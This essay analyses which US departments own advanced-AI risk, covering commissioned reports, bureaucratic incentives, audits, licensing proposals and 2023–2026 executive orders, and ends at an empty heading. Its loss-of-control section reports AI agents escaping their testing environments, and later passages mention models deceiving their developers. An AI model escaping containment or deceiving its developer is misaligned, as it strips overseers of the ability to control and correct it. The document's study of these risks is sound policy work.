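# Government-Commissioned Reports on AI Risk and the Question of Which Department Is Responsible

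## What a commissioned risk report is, and what it means for a department to own a risk

Governments often ask outside firms, research centres and expert panels to assess the risks of advanced AI, partly because no department is clearly responsible for them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run the American firm Gladstone AI, encountered this problem when they began briefing US officials in 2021. They told Billy Perrigo of Time that officials at many of their early briefings agreed the danger was significant, but said that another team or department was responsible for dealing with it (*U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, 2024).

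### What counts as a commissioned report

A commissioned report is an assessment that a government body requests, and usually pays for, but that people outside its staff write. *Publications*, the British government's guidance for civil servants who post documents on its website, defines an "independent report" as one that the government commissioned and a non-government organisation wrote. It classes strategies, action plans and white papers, which set out the government's own position, as "policy papers". The categories can overlap, because "research and analysis" includes studies by officials, by contractors and by people with no tie to government.

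The distinction matters because it determines who is accountable for the text. When a department publishes a strategy, its leaders have approved the text and critics can hold them to it. A commissioned report normally binds nobody. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the action plan that Gladstone wrote for the State Department, has a disclaimer on its first page saying that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the US government. A department can therefore pay for an alarming report and ignore it without having to explain why. But outsiders can also write things that officials would struggle to clear with their superiors, which is a good part of why a department might commission them. The governments that set up the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave its independent expert writers full discretion over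 the content.

An audit also comes from outside the department, but the auditor has a standing right to inspect the department's work. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office examine how departments have spent public money and whether programmes have worked. They usually audit existing programmes, so an audit is poorly suited to a hazard that no department has taken on.

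In a parliamentary inquiry, legislators choose the subject, question ministers and other witnesses, and publish their findings. In Britain the government then replies in writing. For example, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published a report on that strategy on 27 March 2026, received the government's response on 1 June, and printed it in its *First Special Report* (2026). A contractor who delivers a commissioned report has no similar right to a reply unless the contract or a law provides for one.

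A think tank can publish a study without a request from government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, is one such study, a short guide to AI risk for policymakers. It may contain the same analysis as a commissioned report, but when a report is commissioned, a government office has put on record that it wants to know the answer.

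### Owning a risk

The risk owner is the department or office that must assess a risk, act on it and answer for the result. It needs a legal mandate (a law or order that makes the risk its job), the power to make others change what they do, and enough money and staff to deal with the hazard. It also needs a duty to answer for failure, which in practice means an identifiable person whom a minister, a president or a legislature can call to account. A body can have some of these without the others, such as an office that has a mandate to deal with a risk but can only give advice about it.

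British officials work with much the same list. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (2025), the government's guidance on risk, says that each organisation's board should make roles clear, that its most senior official should allocate enough people and skills, and that government should place responsibility for public risks with those best able to control them. Under UK government security policy, if a risk owner wants to accept a risk beyond the organisation's tolerance, the organisation should assign that risk to a named person and document the decision.

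In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the Department of Transportation, holds nearly all the responsibility for aviation safety. Under the U.S. Code's *General requirements* for air safety, the head of the FAA must promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for how companies design, build and maintain aircraft, and by limiting crews' working hours. The head must do so in the way that best tends to reduce or eliminate accidents, so the FAA can't plausibly claim that airliner safety is another department's responsibility.

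The FAA can ground aircraft quickly. After an engine and the structure holding it detached from an MD-11 during takeoff, the FAA sent an emergency order on 8 November 2025 to every known US owner and operator of that model. The order barred each aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs by a method the agency approved. The FAA asked for public comments later, when it adopted the order as a formal rule.

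In 2020 Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years so that the agency could recruit and keep engineers, inspectors, software experts and other specialists for aircraft certification and related regulatory work. More recently, Congress provided $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control. The agency placed over 2,000 candidates in its controller academy in 2025, according to *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, given to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026.

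Bedford was there to answer for the FAA's part in a collision on 29 January 2025 between an Army helicopter and a regional airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, blamed systemic failures by the FAA and the Army. Its chair, Homendy (2026), in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, told senators that the board had been urging the FAA since 2008 to introduce ADS-B In, equipment that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns pilots of a conflict. The helicopter's crew received no audible alert, but she said the equipment could have given them one 48 seconds before the collision.

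Bedford said he "concurred" with the NTSB's findings, according to Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service. In his prepared testimony, he conceded that the FAA had the data and failed to act on it. By then the FAA had closed some helicopter routes around the airport. In March 2026 it had also stopped controllers nationwide from relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart in several classes of busy airspace.

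This case only partly supports single ownership, because the FAA owned the risk and still overlooked or discounted the hazard for years. But ownership did settle who had to change the rules and who had to testify, and a separate investigator made it hard for the agency to act as judge of its own work. If no department owned a risk, senators would first have to work out whom to summon.

Many risks belong to several departments at once. One standard approach is to name a lead department to direct the shared work. Britain relies on this model in emergencies, though a member of a UK parliamentary committee told ministers that several witnesses had complained that the country's resilience systems emphasize response over preparation. Another approach is to set up a coordinating body, such as a council, task force or White House office, which brings departments together but usually has no regulatory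 powers of its own. Harris and colleagues proposed a task force of this kind as an interim way to coordinate safeguards on advanced AI. They wanted the permanent body to be a new agency that could make rules and license developers, which is much closer to the FAA.

Officials in Washington also use the noun "the interagency" for the departments and agencies acting together and for the meetings in which they settle a common position. The State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was one of many sources that "we and the interagency may reference". The phrase accurately describes how officials share such a problem, but it doesn't commit any particular office to doing anything.

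### Weaponization and loss of control

The Gladstone report divides the catastrophic risks of AI into two categories. One is weaponization risk, the risk that people use AI to carry out attacks, such as biological or cyber attacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological attacks is more indirect. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. It remains uncertain how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

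Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Harris and colleagues had in mind a future system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether by accident or because people deliberately released highly autonomous systems. Under the wider definition, loss of control can overlap with a deliberate attack. Someone who releases a self-directed hacking agent has carried out an attack and may also have created a system that nobody controls. A government that assigned attacks to its counter-terrorism officials and loss of control to its technology regulators would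 have to decide which of them should handle that case.

According to both 2026 documents, current systems lack the capabilities for a true loss of control. However, the safety report rests on evidence published before December 2025. In the following year, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments, as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) noted on 4 December. Such an escape does not meet the definition of loss of control as long as the developer can still shut the system down. Even so, these escapes make loss of control much less hypothetical than it was when Gladstone delivered its plan in February 2024.

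Neither risk fits neatly inside one department. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim argue in the Federation of American Scientists guide that governments organise many of their institutions by sector or policy area, while AI risks cut across those boundaries. In the United States, a single powerful model can concern several departments. Health officials have an interest if it can help someone grow a pathogen, the departments of Homeland Security and Energy have one if it can help attack a power grid, and the Commerce Department controls exports of the chips that such models run on. Each sees part of the hazard, but the company makes a single decision about whether to release the model. Loss of control is the harder of the two risks to assign, because there may be no attacker to pursue or weapon to seize, and the trouble can start inside a private company before it has sold anything.

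### Who in Washington can start or stop a policy

A US department can act on its own where Congress has already given it authority and money. It can write rules, enforce them, award contracts and commission reports. It can also stop a policy by not acting on a recommendation, as the FAA did with ADS-B In. The White House sets priorities across departments. The president can issue executive orders telling departments how to use their existing powers. The president can also pick their leaders, with the Senate's consent for the senior posts, and hold up major rules and spending requests through the White House budget office. Executive orders are quick to write, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly, and they cannot create new legal powers or appropriate money.

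Those belong to Congress, which can also force a reluctant agency to act. In December 2020 it gave the FAA 30 days to start work on a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, and a further 24 months to finish it. The NTSB first asked for a collision-avoidance system in all civil aircraft in 1969, but by Homendy's account it took two decades and a mandate from Congress before the FAA put one into use. Congress can also block a policy by refusing to fund it or by passing a law against it. More often, it fails to finish passing a bill. Medill on the Hill reported that when Homendy testified in February 2026, the Senate had passed an aviation safety bill in response to the Washington collision, but the House had not yet approved it. A president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each to override the veto.

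Harris and colleagues assigned the interim safeguards, meant for the first one to three years, to the executive branch. They left the new regulator and a system of criminal and civil liability to Congress, on a timeline of four years or more. The State Department had paid for the plan but had no authority to license AI developers in the United States, so it could not have carried out the part left to Congress even if its officials had all agreed with it.

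## Why AI risk falls between departments

Like the State Department, most US departments can study advanced AI but have no authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Several ordinary features of government cause this gap, and would cause it even if every official took the danger seriously.

### Missions and turf

In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups largely determine an agency's revenue, its staff and equipment, and its goals. A US agency needs authority from a statute to take on a new problem, whereas a company can simply enter a new market. The statute usually describes whatever problem Congress had in mind when it was written. *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) gives the example of the Reclamation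 Act of 1902, which let the US Reclamation Service develop water for irrigation but gave it no authority over flood control. An agency whose statute covers pathogens or power stations has similar trouble with a general-purpose AI model, which overlaps only slightly with its mission.

Officials could ask Congress for a wider mandate, but a new task can reduce an agency's autonomy, because it brings more legislators and interest groups to satisfy. In a passage that Ellison quotes, Wilson called the desire for autonomy the dominant motive of bureaucracies, ahead of large budgets or new powers. By autonomy he meant undisputed jurisdiction over a field, with few rival agencies and few constraints from political superiors. Ellison therefore treats "avoiding unwanted functions" as one of three signs that an agency is defending its autonomy, along with resisting control by elected officials and fending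 off other agencies. Wilson's view differs from that of the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in the 1960s that agencies constantly seek more money, employees and responsibilities. On Downs's theory, several departments should be fighting over AI.

The policy consultant who blogs as davekasten describes some of Wilson's cases in a review of his book *Bureaucracy*. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because it saw no way to "solve" drug trafficking as it could solve a kidnapping. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, though it made up two-thirds of the department's budget. Staff at the Social Security Administration were proud of getting pension cheques out on time, and morale collapsed when Congress also made them judge who was truly disabled.

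AI risk looks a lot like the FBI's narcotics problem, in that several other agencies have some claim to it and nobody can say what solving it would look like. Wilson's theory also fits the Harris brothers' account of their briefings, but the theory is hard to test on such evidence, because an official who says "that isn't ours" may be protecting the agency's autonomy or may just have read the statute correctly.

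Agencies warned about AI risk despite their reluctance to take responsibility for it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024), Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King listed official sources that had linked advanced AI to biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons and other national security risks. These sources included the Defense Department, the intelligence community, a State Department advisory board, and senior officials at the Energy Department and the National Counterterrorism Center. A warning adds nothing to an agency's duties, so they could all have issued warnings without wanting responsibility for the problem.

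### Sectors, shared authority and many hands

Congress seldom gives a whole problem to one agency. The average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of how agencies make policy together. The law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four ways in which Congress divides the work:

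- **Overlapping functions.** Two agencies do essentially the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law.
- **Related assignments.** Each agency covers a different product or sector for the same purpose. The Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for most food, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs.
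- **Interacting assignments.** Agencies with different main missions have to cooperate on one task, as land managers and border agents do along the Mexican border.
- **Required concurrence.** Every agency must approve before something can happen, so any one of them can block it. A power line across federal land may need several such approvals.

AI risk falls mostly under related assignments, where the usual weakness is that no agency is responsible for the whole. Freeman and Rossi's best example is finance. Five federal agencies regulated it by sector, yet some financial institutions that were not banks were not regulated at all, and critics said no agency dealt with the risks that new conglomerates posed. In 2010 Congress created a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system and left most of the existing regulators in place. An AI developer is in a similar position to those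 conglomerates. Hospitals, banks and power companies may all use its model, but their regulators have no authority over the developer.

Such an arrangement can arise without anyone designing it. Freeman and Rossi describe how Congress adds new powers to old ones over decades, and the result may be something no legislator would vote for as a whole. They also point to legislators' self-interest. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new authority, and when several agencies share a job, members can claim credit for popular decisions and blame failures on an agency they don't oversee.

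In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson still wanted to hold individual officials responsible for their own contributions. That is harder when the failure is an omission. For example, if six offices each read a warning about AI and forward it to a seventh, all six may have followed their job descriptions.

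### Budgets and careers

An agency that does accept a new hazard has to pay for the work, and Wilson's account of public budgets shows why this is slow. Unlike a business, which can retain earnings or borrow, an agency has to persuade a legislature to appropriate money. Congress sets a federal agency's staff numbers and pay, and mandates many of the items in its budget. Most agencies cannot save for an emergency, because they must return unspent money to the Treasury when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. An office that wants to hire AI specialists this year must therefore take the money from a programme that already has defenders, or wait for Congress to appropriate more.

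The food stamp case suggests that lack of money is only one obstacle, since the Department of Agriculture tried to give away most of its budget. An agency needs money to take responsibility for a task, but money does not make its leaders want a task they see as outside their agency's mission.

Individual officials have a further reason to hold back. Wilson imagined a manager who tries to shorten the queues at a motor vehicle registry. The cost to the manager's political superiors is "real and immediate", while the benefits are "dubious and postponed", and no legislator gains much from a shorter queue. The imbalance is greater for a hazard that has not yet caused harm. An official who takes responsibility for it must ask for money now, and if the work succeeds, nothing visible happens. If an attack occurs anyway, that official is the obvious person to blame, whereas one who never took responsibility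 can point to the many others involved. This argument extends Wilson's reasoning well beyond queues, and it rests more on incentives than on evidence that AI risk has damaged careers. Some officials also benefit from taking up a problem early. Still, officials have an incentive not to volunteer, and it is strongest for the risks with the least history.

### What happened when agencies had to assess AI risk

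In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which overrode this reluctance in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. It required the agencies responsible for these sectors to assess the risks of AI in them within 90 days and every year after that, and to send the results to the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the work.

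In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then reviewed all 17 assessments, which nine agencies had written about 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO drew six basic activities from federal guidance on risk, checked them with experts inside and outside the agency, and graded whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partially or not at all. It also interviewed officials and sent questionnaires to councils of companies in the sectors.

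| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Shortfall in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two did so partially |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Sixteen did so partially, one not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and severity |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One identified none |
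| Match those measures to specific risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so partially, ten not at all |

The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and list sensible precautions. But only one of the 17 assessments estimated how likely any threat was. Without such estimates, an agency cannot rank its risks, so it has little basis for deciding which precautions to fund first.

Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the pace of change in AI and the lack of data about its use. These are fair excuses, since nobody had a long record of AI incidents in dams or hospitals from which to estimate frequencies. GAO found another cause in Homeland Security's guidance and template, which omitted likelihood, level of risk and a match between risks and precautions. Most of the agencies followed the template, so they left out the same things. GAO did not reveal which agency had which failings, because the information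 might be sensitive. That may be prudent, but it prevents outsiders from telling which agencies did badly.

The auditors recommended only that Homeland Security quickly fix the guidance and share it with all nine agencies. The department agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. Homeland Security said that a March 2025 executive order had led the government to pause its infrastructure security policy while officials reviewed it. The department did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to put it into effect. President Trump had meanwhile revoked the 2023 order that required the assessments.

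A formal assignment produced 17 assessments in three months, more than years of warnings had achieved, but the assessments were not good. A correction that everyone accepted then fell two years behind schedule. The order also covered only AI in each infrastructure sector, and the template's risk categories were limited to attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and failures in their design. Even complete answers would not have given any of the nine agencies the job of deciding whether a developer should release a model.

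### Hypothetical: an AI-assisted biological attack

Suppose a small group uses a commercial AI model to solve problems in producing a pathogen, then releases the pathogen in an American city. The table lists who would handle each part of the job under the usual division of federal work.

| Stage | Part of the job | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Testing the model for dangerous biological capabilities | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, by agreement with developers; Energy Department laboratories can help |
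| Before | Deciding whether to release the model | The developer |
| Before | Looking for plotters | The FBI inside the country, intelligence agencies abroad |
| Before | Controlling access to listed pathogens | The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture |
| Before | Setting policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
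| During | Detecting the outbreak | State and local health departments, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| During | Leading the federal medical response | Health and Human Services |
| During | Coordinating disaster aid | The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of Homeland Security |
| During | Finding the attackers | The FBI |
| During | Cutting off access to the model | The developer; no federal body has this as its ordinary job |
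| After | Prosecuting the attackers | The Justice Department |
| After | Decontaminating buildings | The Environmental Protection Agency, with state and local authorities |
| After | Establishing how the model helped, and making developers change their safeguards | No clear holder |

Most of these jobs belong to an experienced agency, because epidemics and terrorism are old problems. The gaps are in the rows about the model itself. Before the attack, CAISI's testers might know that the model gives useful help with pathogens, while FBI agents might know that a particular group is buying laboratory equipment. Neither fact is alarming enough alone, and neither office has the job of connecting them. After the attack, no agency has the job of investigating the model's role, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of a plane crash.

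The Department of Homeland Security released guidance and analysis on AI and weapons of mass destruction in April 2024, meeting a deadline in the 2023 order, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. But this work did not give the department power over AI developers. The four senators cited September 2023 testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme national security risks from general-purpose frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

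If a loss of control, rather than an attack, caused comparable harm, much more of the work would have no federal department responsible for it.

### Four remedies

The framework that the senators attached to their letter of 16 April 2024 would have filled some of those rows. It applied to future models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. A developer would notify an oversight body before training such a model, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and obtain a licence before release. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a developer could release a low-risk model for anyone to download but a riskier one only to vetted customers.

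They did not choose who should run this system but offered four options: a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or an interagency body.

A new agency suits a problem that, in the senators' words, does not "fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". Gladstone's proposal to the State Department also called for a new regulator. Davekasten uses Wilson's evidence to reach a similar view, that if existing agencies will resist an unfamiliar mission, it may be better to create one whose staff want it, though he admits he has no theory of how to get Congress to agree. A new agency also needs a statute, a budget and specialists before it can refuse a licence.

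Giving the job to an existing lead department is quicker. Commerce already contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports. Energy has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. Wilson's warning applies to both, because a licensing office would compete for attention with the department's older missions. One of Commerce's missions is to promote American business, which could conflict with refusing a licence to a leading American company.

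The senators nevertheless chose Commerce. The U.S. Senate's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced their bill with Senator Maggie Hassan to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the department. They introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

The interagency option was modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks and the president can block a deal. Such a committee would be much stronger than the usual coordinating body. US presidents and Congress have repeatedly created national security coordinators who failed because departments had little reason to follow them. A coordinating body's strength depends heavily on the legal details. Freeman and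 Rossi contrast a pesticide law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies, with the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to consult wildlife officials before major actions. Under the second law, the agency planning the action formally keeps the decision, but in practice the wildlife officials come close to holding a veto, because an agency that ignores them risks penalties and defeat in court.

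The remaining remedy is distributed responsibility, in which every agency handles AI within its own field. The senators did not list this option. It needs no new institution and uses knowledge that agencies already have. Its main weakness, as the infrastructure assessments show, is that the developer's decision falls outside every agency's field.

The choice of department also depends on which risks it must cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the framework but objected to its scope. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked the senators to add loss-of-control risk, which could be catastrophic even when well-meaning people use the systems. The Energy Department is a natural choice for protecting nuclear secrets, but it has no similar advantage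 in handling a model that deceives its own developer.

### The case against a single owner

No single agency could easily match the knowledge spread across the government. Health officials understand pathogens, and the Energy Department understands reactors and warheads. A new AI regulator would have to hire its own experts in these fields or borrow them from other agencies. The senators proposed that other agencies lend specialists to the oversight body, whichever form it took. This seems adequate for licensing a few very large models a year. It would work less well for thousands of ordinary uses of AI in hospitals and factories, where the sector's regulator knows far more about what can go wrong.

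The political scientist Martin Landau raised a more fundamental objection in a 1969 article on redundancy in public administration, where he defended the overlap between agencies that reformers tended to treat as waste. He borrowed the engineer's view that a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any of its components. Freeman and Rossi give a modern example, in which the agency that regulates offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards but the Coast Guard finds the problem when it inspects the rig.

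If two agencies each review every new model, and each misses a dangerous one with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each misses one dangerous model in ten and their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both miss one in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 in a hundred, and with perfectly correlated mistakes the second agency adds nothing. A second reviewer therefore protects the public only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Nine agencies produced the 17 infrastructure assessments, but most of them worked from one template and almost all failed to assess likelihood.

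Landau's argument also assumes that each agency can do the job. Having two agencies gives the public a second chance only if both can stop a dangerous model, rather than just write to the developer. Some critics of redundancy argue that overlap itself encourages neglect, since each agency can assume that the other is handling the problem. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who thinks that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same task.

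A single regulator is also easier to capture, meaning that the industry gradually bends it to its own interests. Having several regulators makes capture harder because companies must spread their lobbying. Capture is a serious worry for AI because a few rich developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and a regulator would want to recruit from those companies. Dividing authority is only a partial defence, because companies may not need to capture any of the regulators if each one is weak.

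Giving one agency all the authority also creates a single point of failure, because a hostile appointee, a budget cut or a long policy review can disable that agency and end the protection it provides. The stalled template is a small example, since a pause at Homeland Security delayed better guidance for all nine agencies.

Merging agencies may not remove the boundaries between them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined parts of more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over jurisdiction in drug investigations persisted, and Freeman and Rossi report that GAO concluded the arrangements could put officers at risk. They argue that consolidation often just moves disputes inside a single agency, and they prefer stronger coordination led by the president. Freeman had worked on such coordination in the Obama White House, so she knew the tools well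 and was perhaps attached to them. In a reply to their article, Biber (2012), another law professor, said there will always be questions about how far to combine or divide decisions.

Expertise and redundancy are good reasons to have several agencies test AI models, watch for attackers and prepare hospitals. They are weaker reasons to divide the power to stop a release, because a developer about to publish a model needs a single decision. Giving that power to one office and the investigation of its failures to another, as the United States does in aviation, would partly address the worry about regulatory capture. The office with the power to stop releases would still depend on Congress for money and on the president for its leadership.

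## How the United States has divided responsibility for AI risk since 2023

Presidents Biden and Trump have divided responsibility for AI risk through executive orders and national security memoranda, and Congress has passed no law assigning it. Between 2023 and 2026, the lead role in testing frontier models moved from a small civilian office in the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. Throughout that period, no office had standing responsibility for deciding whether a developer could release a model.

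### Biden's order and memorandum

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered more than the infrastructure assessments that GAO later criticized. Only the Commerce Department's task had legal force over developers. Commerce was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make demands on industry, to require companies to report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Energy Department was to build tools for judging whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The White House science office was to write screening rules for synthetic DNA that buyers with federal research money would have to follow. A White House AI Council coordinated the departments.

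The order also told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science. The Academies published the study in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute had no statute of its own and could test only what developers chose to show it. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, says these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. Even so, the institute and its British counterpart published results for one model from each company before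 the end of 2024.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided AI testing by type of risk. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (roughly, a model's ability to act by itself). The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and the NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Including system autonomy was about as close as a federal document came to assigning anyone to test for loss-of-control risk. But the institute could only measure the risk, and developers could ignore its findings.

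Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Commerce had proposed but not finished a rule requiring developers to report every quarter, and the revocation removed the basis for that requirement. A few days later Trump told his science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The instruction, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also called for a new action plan.

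### The Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the agreements with developers. Its new remit was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and the examples listed were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but no longer system autonomy.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave CAISI many tasks for its size. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, help other agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings on testing methods at least twice a year. It was also to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

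The plan brought loss of control back into federal policy as a research problem. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. To address biological risk, it called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It also called for Homeland Security's CISA to add AI to its instructions for handling cyber incidents.

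All of this appeared under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". A White House recommendation influences agencies, but it doesn't give them money or authority over companies.

CAISI carried out part of the plan. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine their models before release. This brought its agreements to five of the leading American developers, and it looked like the lead office for testing even though no law had made it one.

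### Executive Order 14409

That changed within a month, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order put the security agencies in charge of a new review process. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions neither CAISI nor the State Department, which had paid for Gladstone's plan and had since reorganised.

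Much of the order is about defending computer systems. The War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had 30 days to prioritize protecting its own systems. CISA had the same time to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to make it easier for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. The Treasury Department had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

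A separate part of the order, on the models themselves, gave three officials 60 days to design the review process together: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. Congress had already required Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks, but the order involved the department only through CISA, its cyber agency. The three officials had to consult the president's science adviser, the director of NIST, and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The order names no overall lead, but CRS, which lists the tasks by lead agency, puts the NSA first for the tests and Treasury first for the agreement with developers.

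The process runs as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on this list.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
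4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The developer's steps are all voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get access, which could be some time before the public does.

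Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense if the goal is to judge how well a model can hack. The agency has long experience breaking into foreign networks and protecting American ones, and it can compare a model's results with classified information that NIST's scientists may never see. But it also has a mixed motive, because early access to a model that hacks well would help it break into networks. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but leaves those limits to be defined in the framework.

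A larger weakness is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. If a model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker, the order would give the NSA director no ground for calling it a covered model, and the developer would have no reason to offer it for this review. A model prone to deceiving its own developer would also fall outside the process unless it was a strong hacker too. The order therefore covers part of weaponization risk and almost none of the risk of losing control of AI. CRS sees the order as continuing a shift from the safety of AI, meaning whether systems act on human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

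CRS also noted that the order relied on money agencies already had. Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and a week after the clearinghouse was due, CRS still found it unclear how the government would pay for it. The order also relied on the Tech Force, a federal hiring scheme, to bring in more cyber specialists, but the scheme had hired only ten people since its launch the previous December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

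### The unpublished framework

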